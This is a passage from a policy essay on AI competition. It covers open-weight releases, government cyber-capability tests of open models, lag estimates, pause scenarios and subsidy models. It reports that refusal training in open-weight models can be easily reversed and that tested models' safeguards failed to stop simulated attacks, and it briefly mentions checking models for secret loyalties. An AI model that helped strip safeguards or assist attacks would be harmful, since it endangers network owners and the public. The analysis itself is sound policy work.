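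Bostrom also thinks openness could reduce the prize for winning. Developers that expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed ahead of safety, but they have to believe that the sharing will continue. He considers early openness less dangerous than late openness, because findings published long before AI becomes dangerous would have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore start open and close later, as OpenAI did. But a promise of openness gives rivals little reassurance if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment.

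### What a release makes permanent

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw the model. UK AISI warns that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Amodei has made the same objection, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). After the release, the developer can't cut off customers who rely on the model, but it can't cut off attackers either.

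Developers can build some safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests. But people who have the weights can retrain it, and UK AISI says they can often reverse this kind of protection easily. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests.

Government institutes have tested how well several open-weight models can help with cyberattacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was still behind the leading American models. UK AISI estimated that by the summer of 2026 the best open models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found mixed results for the model's safeguards, which allowed some help with attacks.

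The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. It performed well below the best American models but better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated company network in the test had no defenders, so a well-protected real network would be harder to attack.

The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, but the public versions have them on. The gap in ability therefore understates how useful an open model might be to a criminal, who could prefer a weaker model that complies to a stronger one that refuses.

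According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report in late September arguing that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers have reason to be wary of its judgment. The institutes have no models to sell, and their tests of earlier open models support the general concern, though not necessarily Anthropic's view of how serious the danger is.

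How much harm a release does also depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. UK AISI describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. If a repair takes three months to reach everyone who needs it, a gap of four to seven months is enough. If it takes a year, attackers have five to eight months to use the new ability against people the repair hasn't reached.

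Other kinds of attack could be much harder to defend against. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to test and make, and people have to agree to take it. Bostrom worries about a future technology that makes destruction easy and protection very difficult. In that case, more defenders with better AI might not be enough, because a single successful attack could do enormous damage. Someone could therefore support open models for cybersecurity but oppose releasing one that helps people create dangerous diseases.

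### The added risk of one more model

Defenders of open weights reply that critics count harm that would happen anyway. Nvidia told Axios that people can misuse any powerful technology and that the risks aren't unique to open systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by asking how much an open model adds to the risk already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools.

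Suppose 100 people want to carry out a certain attack, and 30 would succeed with the tools already available. If 33 would succeed after a new open model comes out, the release adds three successful attacks, and someone deciding whether to allow it should weigh those three against its benefits. If an equally capable open model is already available, the release may add almost none.

This argument works well against anyone who blames open models for every crime committed with them. It is weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because the nearest equivalent may be a closed model that refuses to help. An attacker who can't get past the closed model's safeguards gains a great deal from the open release. Most of the added risk comes from that first open model, so officials would do better to examine it strictly than to treat all open models alike.

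The baseline also shifts with each release, as it does when companies measure their safeguards against their rivals' latest models. If five releases in a row each add three successful attacks, each release looks almost harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the total from 30 to 45.

### Between secrecy and full release

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) points out that different levels of access bring different benefits. A developer can therefore gain some of them without publishing everything. Several proposals are designed to keep outside scrutiny while limiting who can misuse a model.

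Developers could release their weights after a delay. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring companies that want protection from antitrust law to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and free of valuable secrets. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would qualify.

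Delaying a model's open release gives defenders time only if no other developer releases a similar model first. The delay would also do little to slow the race between developers, because it preserves the head start of the developer that waits.

A second proposal gives independent researchers access to models that stay closed to everyone else. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), object that companies now choose the researchers, decide what they may study and can end their access. They propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would do frontier research, train experts to advise governments and examine the internals of companies' models under secure conditions. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but doesn't decide alone whether it is safe to sell.

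Such an institution could find flaws and check for secret loyalties, but it wouldn't give ordinary users an alternative supplier. It would also need a lot of money for a long time. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some of today's frontier companies started with similar aims and took on investors when costs grew, so they want governments, industry and donors to guarantee the funding permanently.

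Konwinski's version is a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He rejects "openness at all costs" and expects the commons to have a smaller budget than the largest companies. If it caught up with them anyway, it would be one more frontier developer, but it might add less competitive pressure than a new company would, since an organisation that publishes its findings isn't trying to keep a head start. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public developer sometimes lowers the risk by entering.

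The oldest of these ideas is to open some kinds of research and close others, which Krakovna (2016) examined in *Clopen AI* soon after OpenAI's launch. Bostrom thinks that sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a developer's goals and governance, which could increase trust without helping a rival build anything. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that developers need some openness to trust one another but rarely need to open everything.

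Safety and capability research can be hard to separate. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. If companies published their safety research but kept their capability research private, someone would have to decide which findings to publish, and a company would be tempted to classify its most valuable ones as capability research.

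Sharing safety research could also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's main calibration, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers didn't speed up. But they would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

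## Whether the field can be kept small

Other developers can learn from published research, but they still need money, chips and skilled staff to build a frontier model. The seventh premise of the case for concentration is that these barriers, perhaps with government help, can keep the field small.

### What keeps newcomers out

Computing power is the biggest barrier to entry. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a newcomer can't compete just by saving up for one large training run. The leading companies' next data centres will cost tens of billions of dollars each.

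Chips are scarce, especially in China, where American export controls limit what companies can buy. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so they have less to reinvest.

Skilled staff are expensive too. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after allowing for the lower cost of living in China.

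Vipra and Korinek expected barriers like these to protect only the most advanced models, with intense competition among the rest. They disagreed with a leaked 2023 memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection from newcomers.

### What lets them in

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests, with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess. Savings like this help a newcomer catch up only if the leaders can't use them too. If a new method halves the computation every developer needs, a company with ten times a newcomer's computing power keeps its tenfold advantage.

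Newcomers can also learn from their rivals' models through *distillation*, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, while about 4 billion were enough to pass much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 on to smaller models. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 80%, one of those smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 29%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

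People who leave a leading company to start another take their expertise with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. They still have to obtain their own computing power, and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has not become one of the nine leading companies.

Governments can pay for some of what newcomers lack. In 2024 China set up a state-backed fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. Stanford HAI also describes government support for China's open-weight models, which come from a wide range of developers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three frontier leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies. If one of them fails, several others can take its place.

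Most of these advantages help a company follow the leaders but not overtake them. A follower can copy a discovery only after somebody has made it, and by the time it has trained a new model, the leaders have moved on. Epoch AI therefore doubts that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out. The premise is fairly strong if it means few companies can lead, but weak if it means few can get within months of the leaders.

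### How far behind the followers are

To estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, Epoch AI made the same comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that day.
2. Look back for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that one.
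3. Count the time since then.

The word "clearly" makes a large difference. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average gap would be six months.

The gap may be even longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, but warns that some private tests may exaggerate it by using outside companies that run the open models badly. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased.

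UK AISI measured only cyberattack ability. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks, so it was four to seven months behind. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

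The institute warns against applying its estimate to other abilities. CAISI tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and found that it matched a February model in cyberattacks but only a December model overall. A developer can train its model especially hard for one kind of work, and a lag in hacking doesn't show how large the lag is in biology, where the dangers and the training data are different. The estimate may not even hold for future hacking tools, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before two large jumps in ability in April.

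| Measured by | What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | General ability, Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
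| UK AISI | Cyberattacks, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the best American models can depend heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible part of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a test in which models had to turn 41 known software flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

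The Chinese lag could also grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may extend it to nine months.

### A year's pause with a four-month lead

The leading companies' closest rivals are one another. The top model has recently kept its place for about seven weeks, so a company that paused alone for a year would probably be overtaken by one of these rivals long before any open-weight developer caught up. The four-month figure matters if all the leading closed developers pause together.

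If the leading developers paused for a year and the best open-weight developer continued at its present speed, it would catch up after four months and be eight months ahead by the end of the year. For most of the pause, the world's most capable model might be one that anyone could download.

The follower might slow down once it had nobody to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. The table shows what would happen if a follower kept its speed until it caught up, then either stayed at that speed or slowed to half of it. The follower's final lead is measured in months of progress at the present pace.

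| Follower's lag at the start | Lead after a year at full speed | Lead after a year if it slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

If the leaders stopped for a year, a follower four months behind would stay behind only if it averaged less than a third of its present speed. The leaders could instead slow down by a third for a year, which would use up their four-month lead without letting the follower pass them. If they have stronger unreleased models, they could slow down more.

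American companies could also keep developing models but release them later. ChinaTalk suggests that if copying is worth about six months of progress to Chinese developers, a six-month delay in releases would slow them about as much as it slowed the Americans. The delay would give the companies more time to test each model, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an accident with an unreleased model.

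### Ways to make the field smaller or more cautious

Governments could try to change the field in several ways, and some of them would increase the number of developers.

| Measure | Number of frontier developers | The leader's lead | Resources for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of the top two | One fewer | Grows to the gap with the third | Pooled, with less duplicated work |
| Licences | Fewer, or no new ones | Safer from newcomers, but unchanged among licence holders | Compliance costs money, but protected profits could pay for it |
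| Higher computing prices for all | May fall if poorer companies give up | May grow, because poorer companies suffer most | Everyone can afford less |
| Subsidy for one developer | Unchanged unless rivals give up | Grows if the leader gets it, shrinks if a follower does | More for the recipient |
| Single public project | One in that country | No domestic rivals; the lead over foreign ones could grow or shrink | Pooled |
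| Cautious public entrant | One more | Shrinks if the entrant gets close | Public money, but more competition for chips and staff |

How much a merger lengthens the lead depends on which developers merge. Based on Epoch AI's scores and the recent pace of progress, a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would have created a lead of about five months over Google in June, but less than three months in October. A merger between Meta and xAI would also remove one developer, but it wouldn't lengthen the lead. Competition authorities would probably object most to a merger between leading developers, the kind that would lengthen the lead. Unhappy staff could also leave the merged company and start a new one.

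Licences can exclude careless developers and keep careful ones, which a limit on the number of developers can't do. They are easiest to enforce while frontier training needs enormous data centres that inspectors can find. But a government might require a licence only for training runs above a certain amount of computation. If a developer later finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth as much computation, it won't need a licence unless the government lowers the threshold.

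A single public project would pool more resources than any merger, though it would also concentrate power in the way Hadshar and Davidson fear. A cautious public entrant would leave the private companies in place. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can lower the risk despite adding a competitor, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The entrant can offer a safer route to AGI only if it is capable of building it. With a budget like Z.ai's, it would probably trail the leaders by months, and private companies would have little reason to slow down for it.

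### When a subsidy for the cautious developer backfires

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. Two developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, while a disaster harms both developers.

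The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

*A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* ÷ (performance)^*θ*

and its performance is

*B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how much extra computing power helps. The most important symbol is *θ* (theta), which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

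Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that four times the computing power doubles performance. A developer starts with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, or an 80% chance. Computing power then becomes cheaper, and the developer buys four times as much for each purpose. If *θ* is 0.5, its odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. If *θ* is 1.5, they fall to about 2.8 to 1, or 74%, because the difficulty of making the more capable system safe has grown faster than the safety work has improved.

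For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that higher prices make a safe outcome more likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example. Nobody has good measurements of these values for frontier AI, so it is hard to know whether a tax on computing power would make development safer or more dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to Dziuda's advice to limit the number of firms and then support those that remain, since extra resources could make even two developers less safe.

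A government could also subsidise only one developer. If the subsidy is so large that the rival can't compete, the recipient no longer has to hurry and can spend heavily on safety. The chance of disaster then falls towards zero. This assumes the recipient only wants to win. If it also wants powerful AI as soon as possible, it may spend the money on speed. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the rival keeps competing and the recipient has more money to race with.

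Choosing the more cautious developer doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on why that developer is cautious and on whether only the winner can cause a disaster.

| How the cautious developer differs from its rival | Who can cause a disaster | Which one to subsidise |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks safety is much harder to achieve | Only the winner | The cautious one |
| It thinks safety is somewhat harder to achieve | Only the winner | Depends on the other conditions |
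| It thinks safety is much harder to achieve | Either developer | Depends on the other conditions |
| It thinks a disaster would cost more | Either developer, or only the winner | Often the less cautious one |

The last row is surprising, but it follows from how the two developers react to pressure. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer's own precautions may not make up for that. If the less cautious developer gets it, that developer is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its cautious rival is less willing to cut safety in response.

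In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, and a subsidy halves the price the recipient pays for computing. Subsidising the less worried developer produces a safer outcome at every value of *θ* tested. With different values for *A* and *B*, subsidising the more worried one is better once *θ* is high enough.

The leading companies seem closer to the cases where subsidizing the cautious developer has uncertain effects than to the one where it reliably helps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar safety grades, which suggests that they differ only slightly in caution. A subsidy large enough to end the race between them would also be expensive. Halving the computing bill of a company that spends $20 billion a year would cost $10 billion a year, and its rivals could still compete.

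Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many numerical examples but didn't prove them for every case. The developers in their model also can't leave the race, so the model leaves out the benefit of a subsidy that persuades a rival to give up. Jensen and colleagues note that the results may not apply to a developer that cares only about safety, as a public entrant might.

### Foreign rivals and protected incumbents

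One objection to all these measures is that a government can limit only the developers within its reach. Four of the nine leading companies in June were Chinese. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as accepting that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that if they slow down more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

American rules would still cover the three leading companies, which put the most pressure on one another. ChinaTalk adds that the United States would lose less ground by slowing down than people expect, because each step forward takes many times more computing power than the one before. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computers would lose less than a third of a step. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

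This reply is strongest for a slowdown of months or a few years. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later, when China may make better chips of its own. Trying to build a longer lead first could also become a reason never to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

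Another objection to licences is that they protect the companies that already have them. New York City limited the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a single one could sell for more than $1 million, so owners had good reason to oppose any increase. Then Uber and Lyft, whose drivers didn't need those licences, took much of the taxis' business. A limit on AI developers could fail in the same ways, by enriching the licence holders and by sending customers to foreign or open-weight models that the licences don't cover.

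Governments could avoid creating that privilege by licensing any developer that passes the same safety tests. That would keep out careless companies but wouldn't necessarily keep the field small. Vipra and Korinek would accept a market with only a few producers but regulate them like public utilities, with reasonable prices, safety standards and equal access for customers. They would also stop those producers from blocking new competitors. These rules would limit the harm that the producers could do to their customers. But the producers would still have to worry about being overtaken by a newcomer, which is one of the pressures a small field was meant to remove.
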